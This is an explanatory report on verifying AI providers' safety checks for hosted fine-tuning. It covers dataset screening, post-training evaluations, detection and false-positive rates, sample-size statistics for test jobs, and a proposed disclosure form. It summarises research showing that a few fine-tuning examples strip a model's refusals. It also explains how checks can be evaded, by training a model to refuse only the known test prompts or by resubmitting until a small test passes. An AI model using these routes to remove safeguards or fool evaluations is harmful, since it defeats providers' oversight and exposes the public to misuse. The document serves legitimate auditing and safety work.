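# How outsiders can verify a provider's safeguards on hosted fine-tuning

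## What is hosted fine-tuning, and what would it mean to verify its safeguards?

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing AI model on a smaller set of examples for a particular use. For instance, a law firm might fine-tune a general language model on its own contracts so that the model's drafts follow the firm's style. The training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to a prompt. In hosted fine-tuning, the customer uploads the examples, and the provider (the company that runs the service) trains the model on its own machines. The customer can use the resulting model over the internet but never receives the weights.

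Providers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for malware. Hosted fine-tuning lets customers change a model after that training, so providers add checks meant to stop customers from removing the refusals. Outsiders, meaning anyone without employee-level access to the service, cannot watch these checks run. To verify the checks, outsiders need evidence beyond the provider's word that they run and work.

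By January 2024, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon all offered fine-tuning to customers or had announced plans to, according to Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024). OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning platform to new customers on May 7, 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page. Models that customers have already trained will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. Hosted fine-tuning continues elsewhere. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) marks the first anniversary of a service that lets customers direct the training with their own code. OpenAI's closure matters for verification because researchers have done much of their testing on its platform, and outsiders who never used it can no longer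 repeat that work there.

### One job, from upload to use

A fine-tuning job starts with a file of training examples. On OpenAI's service, each line holds a sample conversation with the answer the customer wants. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide sets a minimum of ten lines and recommends starting with 50.

Dataset screening comes before training. Microsoft offers fine-tuning of OpenAI models on its Azure cloud, and its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes how software checks the data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If the software finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails, the customer gets a message naming the categories, and Microsoft does not charge for the job. Such screening generally uses pointwise detection, judging each training example by itself, so a dataset can pass even if its examples together teach a model something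 harmful.

After training, the provider tests the new model before the customer may use it. OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories, each with its own pass threshold, and blocks it if too many answers in a category fail. Microsoft tests the model by simulating conversations with it. The results depend heavily on the choice of prompts. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) found that several models with deliberately damaged safeguards looked relatively safe on a standard set of harmful requests. The damage showed only when the researchers adapted the requests to what each model had learned in training.

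A log that a customer posted on OpenAI's forum in February 2026, under the title *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, shows how long the steps took in one job. Validating the files took seven seconds and training took 47 minutes. The safety evaluation began in the same second the new model was created, hit an internal error, and restarted twice in the next 41 minutes before the whole job failed. The log does not show whether the seven-second validation searched for harmful content or only checked the file's format.

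If the model passes, the provider gives the customer an identifier to use in place of the base model's name. From then on, the provider can run inference-time filters, which check prompts and answers while the model is in use. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) distinguishes filters that use a separate, unmodified model from those in which the fine-tuned model checks itself. Self-checking is riskier because the customer's data may have trained the model to overlook the problem. The provider can also monitor the account for repeated rejections or a run of suspiciously similar jobs. Account monitoring can connect events that look harmless in isolation, but it is the hardest layer for an outsider to observe because a customer may notice nothing until the provider suspends the account.

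### Why the service needs safeguards of its own

A model's refusals are a product of its weights, and fine-tuning changes the weights. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the goal of the training as a formula. Let θ stand for the original weights and Δθ for the change to them. Each example *i* consists of standing instructions *s*, a user's message *u* and the desired answer *a*. The training looks for the Δθ that minimizes

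Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

The formula trains the model to make the customer's answers as probable as possible. It does not reward the model for continuing to refuse harmful requests, so the refusals persist only if the new examples happen not to affect them or the provider adds something to protect them.

The 2023 study, by researchers at Princeton, Stanford, Virginia Tech and IBM, measured how easily fine-tuning removes a model's refusals. The team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's openly released Llama-2, then gave each model 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of use that the companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored the answers for harm from 1 to 5. Ten harmful training examples, costing less than $0.20, were enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with nearly any harmful instruction. Ten examples with no openly toxic content had a similar effect. Popular, harmless datasets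 also weakened both models' refusals, though less severely, so a customer could make a model less safe without intending to or knowing it.

The team shared these results with OpenAI before publication, and Qi and Zeng cautioned on the project's web page that OpenAI might since have added protections that were absent during the experiments. OpenAI also set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The study is therefore good evidence about one service in 2023 but weak evidence about any service today. However, in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a common set of tests on newer open models and found that harmless data can still damage safety training. They also found that a defense built for one phase of fine-tuning rarely stops attacks aimed at another, which supports using several layers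 of checks.

### Five claims that are easy to confuse

When a provider says it checks fine-tuned models for safety, it could mean that a check exists, that the check runs on every job, that it stops known attacks, that it stops unpublished attacks, or that it stays in force after updates. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

The easiest claim to confirm is that a safeguard exists. If a customer uploads plainly prohibited data and gets a rejection that names the type of harm, there is some check in place. If the same upload produces a working model with no warning, that is evidence against the claim. Malfunctions can also provide evidence. The February error messages showed customers the internal name of one evaluation, refusals_v3, and when it runs.

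It is much harder to establish whether the check runs on every job. The February failure is mild evidence that it does, because the job failed when the evaluation could not finish, and other customers with unrelated datasets reported the same outcome. But in a later thread, *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again*, a customer who hit the error could not tell whether the model, which already existed by then, was usable anyway. A job that skipped the check would be evidence against the claim. *Fine-tuning blocked*, a complaint from one customer, comes close. It describes a file that OpenAI rejected as unsafe for newer models but that went through for GPT-3.5. If the account is accurate, the screening differed between base models. OpenAI also gives customers usable copies of a model from earlier points in its training, and a claim about every job ought to cover those copies.

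A researcher can support the claim that a safeguard stops known attacks by rerunning published attacks and seeing the provider block them. But when Egler and colleagues used OpenAI's service to reproduce eight published attacks in 2025, all eight got past the defenses then in place.

The best available substitute for testing a safeguard on unpublished attacks is to test it on kinds of attack that its designers kept out of its development. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* did this for attacks that hide harmful content in encoded text. A detector that reads the model's internal activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing a prompt, reached over 99% accuracy and also worked on families of encoding absent from its training. That is encouraging, but the same researchers chose both the training and the test attacks, and they did not test a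 different method that another group had described at about the same time. A single new attack that works would be evidence against the claim that the safeguard handles unpublished attacks.

Updates can make any of these findings out of date. If an outsider resubmits the same job every month and always gets the same verdict, the safeguard has probably stayed in place. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a dataset that had once passed OpenAI's evaluation now failed it with identical settings. The reply was that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent a recurrence. When a customer in another thread, *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error*, asked for a release note about a similar fix, the person answering had nothing more to share. Outsiders learned of both cases because blocked customers complained. They would be less likely to hear of a change that made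 the checks more lenient, because customers would have no reason to complain.

### What it means for a check to "stop" attacks

No check is perfect, so a claim that a check stops attacks needs two numbers. The detection rate is the share of adversarial fine-tunes that the check flags. Adversarial fine-tunes are models whose training was meant to remove their safeguards or to hide that the safeguards are gone. The false positive rate is the share of harmless fine-tunes that the check flags by mistake.

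Suppose a provider handles 1,010 fine-tuning jobs, of which 10 are adversarial. Its check flags 6 of the adversarial jobs and 10 of the 1,000 harmless ones, so its detection rate is 60% and its false positive rate is 1%. The 4 adversarial models it missed reach their owners, and 10 of its 16 alarms are false. When attacks are rare, even a low false positive rate can produce more false alarms than real ones.

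The two rates also depend on each other. Egler and colleagues built an automated auditor, itself a language model, that gives each fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10. Whoever runs it must decide which score counts as an alarm. With the auditor's full set of tools, the results were as follows:

| False positive rate allowed | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 56.2% |
| 5% | 60.1% |

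A provider could truthfully report any of these detection rates for the same system, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate. The researchers ran 100 audits on harmless models, 20 on each of five, so a 1% false positive rate is a single mistaken audit. Results from five models are weak evidence of how often the auditor would wrongly flag the work of thousands of real customers.

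### Levels of access

An outsider's measurements are limited by the access the provider grants. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual levels. With black-box access, an auditor can only submit inputs and study the outputs. White-box access gives the auditor the full system, including the weights and activations. Grey-box access falls between these two and gives the auditor some internal information but not all of it. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the company built and runs the system, such as source code, documentation, training data and the results of internal tests.

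A fine-tuning customer doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning among the techniques that require white-box access or something close to it, but a customer can fine-tune, within the provider's limits, without seeing the weights. In other respects the customer has black-box access, which makes safeguards harder to study because an auditor cannot examine filters separately from the rest of the system. If a fine-tuned model appears to refuse a harmful request, the refusal may come from the model itself or from an inference-time filter, and an outsider who sees only the answer may be unable to tell which.

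Unlike a policy manual, a black-box test job shows what actually happened, at least once. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system under audit. To verify that a check runs on every job, though, an auditor would naturally look to the provider's own logs, which requires outside-the-box access, and even those logs may be sparse. Microsoft records only whether a model was deployable and does not store training data as part of the evaluation. An auditor could count these verdicts but would need other records to judge whether they were right.

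### Why one success outweighs many failures

If a provider claims that its safeguards prevent customers from removing a model's refusals, one confirmed case of a customer doing so refutes the claim. Failed attempts can never prove the claim and only put a limit on how weak the safeguards can be.

Suppose an outsider makes *n* independent attempts, each with the same probability *p* of getting through. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit on *p* at the conventional 95% confidence level. That limit is 14% after 20 failures, 3% after 100, and about 1% after 300. If the rate were 3%, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, unless account monitoring cut the attempts short. At the 2023 price of $0.20 a job, those attempts would cost $20.

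The assumptions also make the safeguard look stronger than it is. Twenty variations on one method are closer to one attempt than to twenty, and real attackers pick the approach they think most likely to work. An outsider's attacks may fail as much from a lack of skill or time as from the strength of the defense. The weaker claim that the checks reduce misuse is harder to refute, because it allows for some attacks getting through. Testing it would require measuring the detection rate on attacks the provider did not choose, along with the false positive rate.

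## What do providers say about their safeguards, and how much of it can be checked?

OpenAI and Microsoft publish the fullest accounts of how they check fine-tuned models, but neither gives a detection rate or a false positive rate. Google, Amazon and Thinking Machines Lab publish general rules on misuse but much less about checks on fine-tuning. A customer can confirm some of what these companies describe, mainly that a check ran and what verdict it gave. Outsiders must rely almost entirely on the provider's word for how often the verdicts are right.

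### OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI names the 13 categories in which it tests a model after training. Nine have definitions that an outsider could apply. "Illicit", for instance, covers advice on illicit acts such as shoplifting, and others cover hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI defines each of the other four ("advice", "propaganda", "sensitive" and "highly-sensitive") as content that violates its policies, so an outsider can't tell from the definition what would make a model fail. No category deals specifically with malware or biological weapons, though "illicit" presumably covers requests for help with either.

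When a model fails, OpenAI tells the customer which categories fell short of their thresholds, and the customer can find the details in the job's event log under "moderation_checks". These events are the most useful evidence that any of the five companies gives its customers, because they tie a result to a particular job. But OpenAI does not publish the thresholds, the test prompts or how many there are in each category. It also advises customers to run their own evaluations.

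OpenAI describes its screening of customers' data in *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide to a method in which the customer supplies a grader, a program that scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Both the training data and the test data must pass an automated screening, which begins when the job starts rather than when the customer uploads the file. OpenAI gives no criteria for this screening. Its guide to supervised fine-tuning, the ordinary kind in which a model learns from example answers, does not describe any screening of the data.

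Three details in that guide affect what an outsider could check:

- Once a file has passed, the customer can use it again "without delay". This suggests that OpenAI does not screen the file a second time. If so, a file approved under an older version of the screening would keep its approval after OpenAI made the screening stricter.
- OpenAI describes screening for the data but not for the grader, even though the grader determines which answers the training rewards.
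- A customer can pause a job and use the model as it stands at that point, but only after the usual safety screening. OpenAI makes no such explicit statement about the copies it saves automatically during training.

Microsoft's checks on Azure are simpler. The company looks for the same four types of harm in the training data and in the finished model's answers, and none of the four matches OpenAI's "illicit" category. As described, the evaluation would not catch a model that had learned to help with fraud or malware unless its answers also contained one of the four types.

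Microsoft sets the thresholds for rejecting training data and blocking fine-tuned models, and customers cannot change them. These thresholds are separate from the content filters that customers can configure for their own applications, so a customer with permission for looser filters should still face the same evaluation. Such a customer could test this claim. However, Microsoft does not publish the severity level at which it rejects data or the rate of harmful answers at which it blocks a model.

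Microsoft keeps only the final verdict, which protects customers' confidential data but makes mistakes hard to investigate. If a customer disputes a verdict, or a model that passed turns out to be dangerous, Microsoft's log would not contain a record of how close the model came to the threshold.

The description may also be out of date. It is labelled "preview" and lists GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 as the most advanced models available for fine-tuning. By April 2026, Microsoft was letting customers fine-tune o4-mini, a reasoning model, from more than 13 Azure regions (Microsoft, 2026). An outsider cannot tell from the description whether o4-mini goes through the same evaluation.

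### Google, Amazon and Thinking Machines

Google offers fine-tuning through a cloud service long known as Vertex AI and now part of its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* covers the steps from choosing a base model to trying out the result. The instructions include no safety screening of the dataset and no safety test of the finished model. The only evaluation they mention is optional and measures quality, which in the sample code means the fluency of the answers.

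Google Cloud also offers preference tuning, which trains a model on human feedback, and continuous tuning, which further trains a model that a customer has already tuned. Its overview of these methods describes no safety checks either. Google may well run checks that it leaves out of its instructions. If so, outsiders have no published claim to test, and a customer whose job succeeds cannot tell whether Google checked the model.

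Google does describe how it monitors models in use. Authorized employees may look at prompts that its systems flag, and Google Cloud may suspend a customer who fails to address the problem. But Google Cloud says customers can be exempt from this prompt logging when they use models that Google does not class as frontier models. Those who have signed a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt by default, and others can ask to opt out. So evidence that Google monitors one account would not show that it monitors all of them.

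Amazon Bedrock gives customers access to models from several companies. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes rules for particular models. For most OpenAI models, Amazon keeps traffic that its classifiers flag for up to 30 days. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, with a temporary exception for some customers. These rules cover prompts and answers, and none mentions fine-tuning. For Bedrock in general, AWS says only that it "may use" automated detection, and no observation could contradict that. AWS's *Model customization access and security* covers a different kind of security, the permissions that Bedrock needs to read a customer's training files.

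Thinking Machines takes a similar position on Tinker. Its *Service Terms of Use* (2026) allow but do not oblige the company to monitor what customers do, and they make customers responsible for their own datasets. Its *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) forbids customers from removing a model's safeguards to produce prohibited content. This rule gives the company grounds to act against a customer who breaks it, but it is not evidence that the company would notice the violation.

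Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* makes a broader case for hosted fine-tuning. It argues that services like Tinker carry more potential for misuse than ordinary access to a model, but less risk than releasing its weights, because the provider can monitor usage, maintain guardrails and revoke access. This is a reasonable account of what a provider can do, but the company does not specify which guardrails it runs on Tinker or how often it has revoked access.

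Such guardrails would achieve little for some models on Tinker, because customers can download the weights of certain open models, including their own modified versions. In July 2026 the company released Inkling, its first model. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the full weights became available for download at the same time as Inkling went live on Tinker. Someone whom Tinker blocked from fine-tuning Inkling could therefore download the weights and fine-tune the model elsewhere.

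Thinking Machines therefore assumed that users could remove Inkling's refusals, and it defends the release with tests of what would happen if they did. It trained versions of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, and found that they gave no more help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons than existing open models did. Four outside organizations also tested the models before release. If these results are right, Inkling adds little risk even when every safeguard fails. The argument does not apply to a more capable model with private weights, whose safety depends much more on the checks on fine-tuning.

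Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* offers outside researchers up to $50,000 in Tinker credits for work on open-weight models, and its suggested topics include fine-tuning to remove safeguards. However, Tinker's service terms forbid customers to use it for "benchmarking or competitive analysis" of the service. A grant holder could clearly study how fragile a model's refusals are, but it is less clear whether they could measure and publish how often Tinker's own monitoring catches an attack.

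### Which services remain in December 2026

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. It stopped accepting new customers in May 2026, and on July 2 it shut out existing customers who had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The rest can start new jobs until January 6, 2027. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the "mini" versions of both are due to shut down on January 14, and their fine-tuned versions will stop working the same day.

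Researchers who still have access have about a month to train new models and, for these base models, eight more days to study them. The July cutoff probably cut off many researchers already, since a team that had finished its project would have had little reason to keep using its models. Some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity with OpenAI for a model after its shutdown date. That could preserve a few fine-tuned models for study, but it would not let anyone test the checks on new jobs.

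Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Thinking Machines all offered fine-tuning during 2026. OpenAI's notice covers its own platform but not Microsoft's, even though the two companies offer some of the same models. The latest evidence that Microsoft's and Amazon's services are running is from April. Both are very likely still running in December, but the evidence is weaker than for Google, whose overview dates from August, or Thinking Machines, whose Tinker service is more than a year old.

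Although other services remain, the closure leaves outsiders worse off because OpenAI listed the most test categories and gave customers the most detailed results. Of the four other companies, only Microsoft describes a safety test that every fine-tuned model must pass before the customer can use it.

### How the Future of Life Institute assesses fine-tuning protection

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, compares AI companies in its AI Safety Index. One indicator covers how well companies protect their models' safeguards from fine-tuning. In the late 2025 edition, this indicator has a short entry for each of eight companies, with no numerical scores. Each entry links to its source documents, most of which the companies published themselves. The entries are a useful collection of what companies have made public, but they contain no test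 results.

The entries for Anthropic and Google both include the sentence "Safety mitigations are in place." Anthropic's entry covers Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model that customers could fine-tune through Amazon Bedrock, and cites a 2024 post on Amazon's blog. Google's entry covers five Gemini models that customers could fine-tune through Vertex AI, and links to the safety settings for the Gemini API, the interface through which developers send prompts to Google's models.

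That link does not support a claim about fine-tuning. As of October 2026, Google's *Safety settings* page describes filters on prompts and answers in five categories, including hate speech and dangerous content. Developers can adjust these filters, which are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models. Three of the five models in the index entry belong to the Gemini 2.5 family. Some protections, such as those against content that endangers children, are always on. The page does not mention fine-tuning, and it covers the Gemini API rather than Vertex AI. Google may have revised the page since the institute used it. The current version shows at most that filters are available when someone uses a model, and it provides no evidence that Google screens training data or tests fine-tuned models.

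OpenAI's entry has the opposite problem. The Future of Life Institute recorded in its July 2025 edition that OpenAI's safety mitigations were in place, but dropped the statement from the later edition without explanation. The later entry links to OpenAI's guides to supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning, and by June 2026 both guides described the 13-category test. Unless OpenAI added those descriptions after the institute consulted the guides, the institute omitted the statement for the company with the best-documented checks and kept it for one whose source did not cover fine-tuning. The linked documents are therefore better evidence of which providers have safeguards than the index's own statements.

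### The missing figures

OpenAI and Microsoft describe their checks without giving the threshold values, test prompts, error rates, version history, or share of jobs that each check blocks. This information would make the providers' claims much easier to evaluate. The other companies' claims are so general that an outsider would need more basic facts first.

| Claim | What is missing |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: each of 13 categories has a pass threshold | The 13 values, the number and source of the prompts, how often the scoring is wrong, the dates of changes |
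| OpenAI: training data must pass automated screening | The criteria, the share of files rejected, the error rates, whether approved files face new versions of the screening |
| Microsoft: fixed thresholds apply to the data and the model | The severity level and acceptable rate, the simulated conversations, the error rates, which newer models the evaluation covers |
| Google: staff may review flagged prompts | Whether fine-tuned models get any extra checks, how many customers are exempt, how often staff act |
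| Amazon: Bedrock may use automated abuse detection | Whether it does so for fine-tuned models, and what it detects |
| Thinking Machines: the provider can monitor, maintain guardrails and revoke access | Which guardrails run on Tinker, on which jobs, and with what results |

A threshold value would be hard to interpret without the number of prompts. Suppose a provider blocks a model if more than 10% of its answers in a category are harmful, and that a customer's model gives harmful answers to 15% of prompts of that kind. The model ought to fail. If the test has 50 prompts, the model passes when it gives five or fewer harmful answers, and the chance of that is

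P(X ≤ 5) = Σₖ₌₀⁵ C(50, k) · 0.15ᵏ · 0.85⁵⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.22

So the model would pass about one time in five by luck. With 500 prompts and the same 10% threshold, its chance of passing would be well under 1%. A customer who could resubmit the same data several times would have a good chance of passing the smaller test, unless the provider noticed the repeated attempts.

The calculation also assumes that the prompts are a fair sample of what the model will face, and Egler and colleagues' results show that a standard set may not be. If a provider published only its threshold and the size of its test, outsiders still could not tell whether its prompts were a fair sample.

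The share of jobs blocked is the easiest number to publish, but it is easy to misread because it doesn't show how many of those jobs were attacks. In the earlier example of 1,010 jobs, the check flagged 16 (1.6%), and six of those were real attacks. A check that flagged 16 harmless jobs and no attacks would block the same share. A rising share could mean that attacks have become more common, the provider has tightened a threshold, or a new version of the check has a fault. The share is informative when the provider also publishes the check's error rates and a dated list of changes.

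Providers have a good reason to keep their exact test prompts private, because a customer who knew them could train a model to refuse those prompts and comply with everything else. This reason is weaker for thresholds, since customers already learn which categories they failed. It hardly applies to error rates or the dates of changes, which reveal how good a check is but not how to get around it. Publishing a low detection rate might encourage attackers to try, but anyone who pays for a fine-tuning job can already do so.

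A provider could also publish how many prompts there are, who wrote them, which harms they cover and how often it replaces them, without releasing the prompts themselves. It could let an auditor read the full set in confidence.

### Reporting standards that could apply

Two existing proposals cover much of this ground, although both are general standards and not specific to fine-tuning services. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang, Reuel and Casper, 2025) recommends that every report on an AI evaluation give readers the context they need to interpret it, under six topics: who the auditors are, what the evaluation covered, their methods, their access and resources, how they protected the integrity of the process, and how others reviewed the work. The researchers compared existing evaluation reports and found that most left out important context, such as auditors' conflicts of interest and their access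 to the model.

An audit card would make almost any claim about fine-tuning safeguards easier to assess. Suppose a provider says its screening stopped 95% of attacks. That result would be much stronger evidence if an independent team had chosen the attacks and could publish whatever it found than if the provider's own staff had chosen attacks they had already used to build the screening. The card would show which was the case, but it would not by itself give the false positive rate or show that the same screening ran on customers' jobs.

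The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, offers developers a template to fill in with its *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems*, also from 2025. The developer first states what the safeguards must achieve, then describes them, gathers evidence that they are sufficient, plans how to reassess them after release, and explains why the evidence and the plan are good enough.

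The requirement to state a goal in advance is especially valuable here. None of the five companies says in its account of these checks what level of protection it aims to achieve. OpenAI's 13 thresholds imply 13 goals, but an outsider who does not know the values cannot judge whether they are strict enough. If a provider committed to stopping, for example, 90% of attempts by a customer with $1,000 and no special expertise, a test could show that it had fallen short. The plan for reassessment would help keep the evidence current as the provider updates its checks.

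The institute's template gives a structure for the provider's argument, and audit cards describe the conditions under which someone tested it. A hosted fine-tuning service makes a separate decision about every customer's model, so outsiders also need a third kind of record that shows how many jobs went through the checks, in addition to study results on how the checks performed.

### A disclosure form for fine-tuning safeguards

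The form below combines these elements. It would begin with the name of the service, the base models and training methods it covers, the reporting period, and the version of each check in use. The rest has one row for each of the five claims a provider might make.

| Claim | What the provider would publish | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| A check exists | The stage at which it runs, the harms it covers with usable definitions, and what a customer sees after a failure | Submit a small test job, with permission where the terms require it, and compare the response with the description |
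| It runs on every job | Counts of jobs submitted, rejected, failed, blocked and released; the number of released models and saved copies with a completed test; all exemptions; what happens when a test crashes | Compare the counts with the provider's job logs, and compare customers' own results with the published rules |
| It stops known attacks | The published attacks tested, the number of jobs for each, the detection rate and false positive rate at the threshold in use, and the date | Rerun the same attacks and compare the rates |
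| It stops unpublished attacks | Who devised the attacks, whether the safeguard's designers had seen them, the number of distinct methods, the time and money spent, and every result | Have an independent team repeat the exercise with new methods |
| It stays in force after updates | A dated list of changes to prompts, thresholds and detection software; results on a fixed test set before and after each change; how the provider treats files and models it approved earlier | Resubmit the same jobs over time and look for changes that the list does not explain |

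The counts in the second row should add up, which makes gaps easier to find. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 jobs in three months. It rejects 300 datasets, 500 jobs fail or end early for technical reasons, it blocks 200 finished models, and it releases 9,000. If its records show completed tests for only 8,940 of the released models, then 60 reached customers without one. The provider would have to explain whether those customers had an exemption, the test crashed, or something else went wrong. The provider also needs to count saved copies separately.

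A provider could make the form more useful by adding a version label to each customer's result. Customers could then check their labels against the published list of changes and notice if the provider had used an unlisted version. The name refusals_v3 appeared in customers' error messages in February, which suggests that OpenAI already numbers at least some versions of its tests. Publishing the date each version came into use would have taken little effort and answered some of the questions that customers raised on the forum.

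The fourth row is the easiest for a provider to fill with flattering numbers. A company could have a friendly team try variations of one method and report that all of them failed. The form therefore includes the number of distinct methods, the effort spent and every result, including successful attacks the provider has since fixed. The provider could withhold an attack's technical details until it had fixed the weakness, but it would still report that the attack had worked.

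Some of these fields would require providers to keep records they may not have. Microsoft, for instance, could keep each model's scores and the test version without storing any training data, which would preserve most of the privacy its current policy offers. Measuring error rates requires separate experiments, because a provider does not know which of its customers are attackers. It would have to submit its own adversarial and harmless jobs through the system customers use, and report how many of each the checks flagged.

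## What can an outsider learn by submitting test jobs?

A customer can run a smaller version of this experiment without the provider's help by submitting some datasets that the provider's rules plainly prohibit and some that are harmless, then counting how many of each the service blocks. The counts show roughly how often the checks miss obvious violations and how often they block legitimate work. They give only hints about why the service blocked a particular job, and very little evidence about whether it would catch attackers who disguise their data.

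Computer scientists Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur make the general case for black-box testing in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. A black-box test examines the system that customers actually use, whereas an auditor who sees only the training data or the code must guess how the finished system behaves. The black-box auditor needs little cooperation from the company, does not have to see its trade secrets, and can reuse the same test when the company replaces the software behind the service. They contrast this with auditing human recruiters, who would have to spend time on mock applications and could hide their real preferences.

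These advantages mostly carry over to fine-tuning, where the dataset is the input and the verdict is the output. If the provider recognizes the tester and treats those jobs differently, however, the results will not reflect other customers' experience. Cen and Alur also acknowledge that black-box tests cannot show what a company intended or whether its internal practices are sound.

### Designing the test

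A tester first needs a claim specific enough for test jobs to disprove. "We screen for harmful content" is too vague. "At least 95% of datasets made up entirely of severe hate speech fail to produce a usable model" is better because it specifies the kind of data, the outcome and the acceptable miss rate. This claim covers jobs stopped by either dataset screening or post-training evaluation. To test the screening alone, the tester would count only jobs stopped before training.

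*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) recommends the same starting point for regulators. In its scheme, an authority sets the acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs it applies to before anyone measures the system. A tester who saw the results first could pick a standard that the provider just met or just missed.

The next task is to build the datasets in matched groups. For the hate speech claim, a group could have three:

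- **Prohibited:** conversations in which the model writes abusive messages about an ethnic group.
- **Borderline:** history lessons that quote such messages in order to explain them.
- **Harmless:** history lessons that contain no abuse.

All three datasets should have the same format, number of examples and approximate length, so that any difference in the verdicts probably comes from the content. The prohibited data can be offensive without being dangerous, because working instructions for serious harm would add nothing to the test.

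Two people who have not seen the results should label each dataset, and any dataset they disagree about belongs in the borderline group. Borderline datasets have no right verdict, so they should not count toward passing or failing. They show which ambiguous data the provider accepts and which it rejects. One useful borderline dataset pairs harmful requests with refusals. Training on it should make a model safer, but a filter that reacts to the requests might reject it. A user who replied in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3* warned that OpenAI's initial scan can reject such files.

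The tester should draw the prohibited datasets at random from a large and varied pool, use no example twice, and submit the three kinds of dataset in random order. The order matters because the provider may react to the account as well as the data. If a tester submits 60 prohibited files in a row and the provider restricts the account after the tenth, the other 50 rejections give no information about the screening. If harmless files were mixed in, the tester would notice the restriction when those were rejected too.

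### How many jobs are enough?

The earlier calculation for failed attacks also gives a 95% upper bound on the miss rate, *p*, which is the share of prohibited datasets of the chosen kind that would produce a usable model. For *n* independent jobs, all blocked:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

1 − p = 0.05^(1/n)

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the service blocks 60 of 60 prohibited datasets, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is 4.9%. If it blocks 300 of 300, the bound is 1.0%. For samples of this size, 3/n is a good approximation, where n is the number of prohibited datasets submitted.

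Biostatisticians use the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, rearrange it to choose the sample size in advance. To show that the miss rate is below some limit p₀, a tester needs at least

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p₀)

jobs, all blocked. That means 59 jobs for a limit of 5% and 299 for a limit of 1%. Carter and Woolson warn against calling a treatment harmless because nobody in a small trial came to harm. The warning applies equally to a service that blocks ten datasets out of ten, since its miss rate could still be as high as 26%.

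A good service can fail a test that permits no misses. If its true miss rate is 1%, it will block all 60 datasets only 55% of the time. A test with 93 jobs and one permitted miss gives the same assurance that the rate is below 5%, and this service would pass it 76% of the time. But the tester must choose between the two plans before submitting anything, because extending a 60-job test to 93 after seeing a miss would give a bad service two chances to pass.

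Testers who want to decide when to stop as results come in need a different method. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) treats a test as a series of bets. In a simple version, the tester starts with an imaginary $1 and bets against the hypothesis that the miss rate is 5% or more. Each blocked dataset multiplies the money by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, and each miss cuts it to a fifth. If the hypothesis is true, the bets make no money on average, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20. The tester can stop and reject the hypothesis on reaching $20, which takes 73 jobs with no misses or 113 with one. With no misses, this is a few more jobs than a fixed plan needs, but the test can still succeed after a miss.

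The tester's starting presumption also matters. Cen and Alur compare it to the burden of proof in law. If the tester presumes that the safeguards work, a test of five jobs with no misses doesn't challenge that presumption, and the provider has no reason to allow a larger test. The provider needs a large test if the tester instead presumes that the miss rate is too high, because a small one can't show otherwise. The calculations above use this second presumption, which is better for checking a company's claim about its own safeguards.

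### What would it cost?

Providers charge for training by the token, a piece of text that is usually a little shorter than a word. If each dataset has 50 examples of 400 tokens and the training goes through the data three times, a job uses 60,000 tokens. The table applies this figure to OpenAI's price list from November 2026 and to that of Together AI, a company that fine-tunes open models for its customers. It assumes that the provider charges for every job, including those it blocks.

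| Model | Price per million training tokens | One job | 60 jobs | 300 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini (OpenAI) | $5.00 | $0.30 | $18 | $90 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | $25.00 | $1.50 | $90 | $450 |
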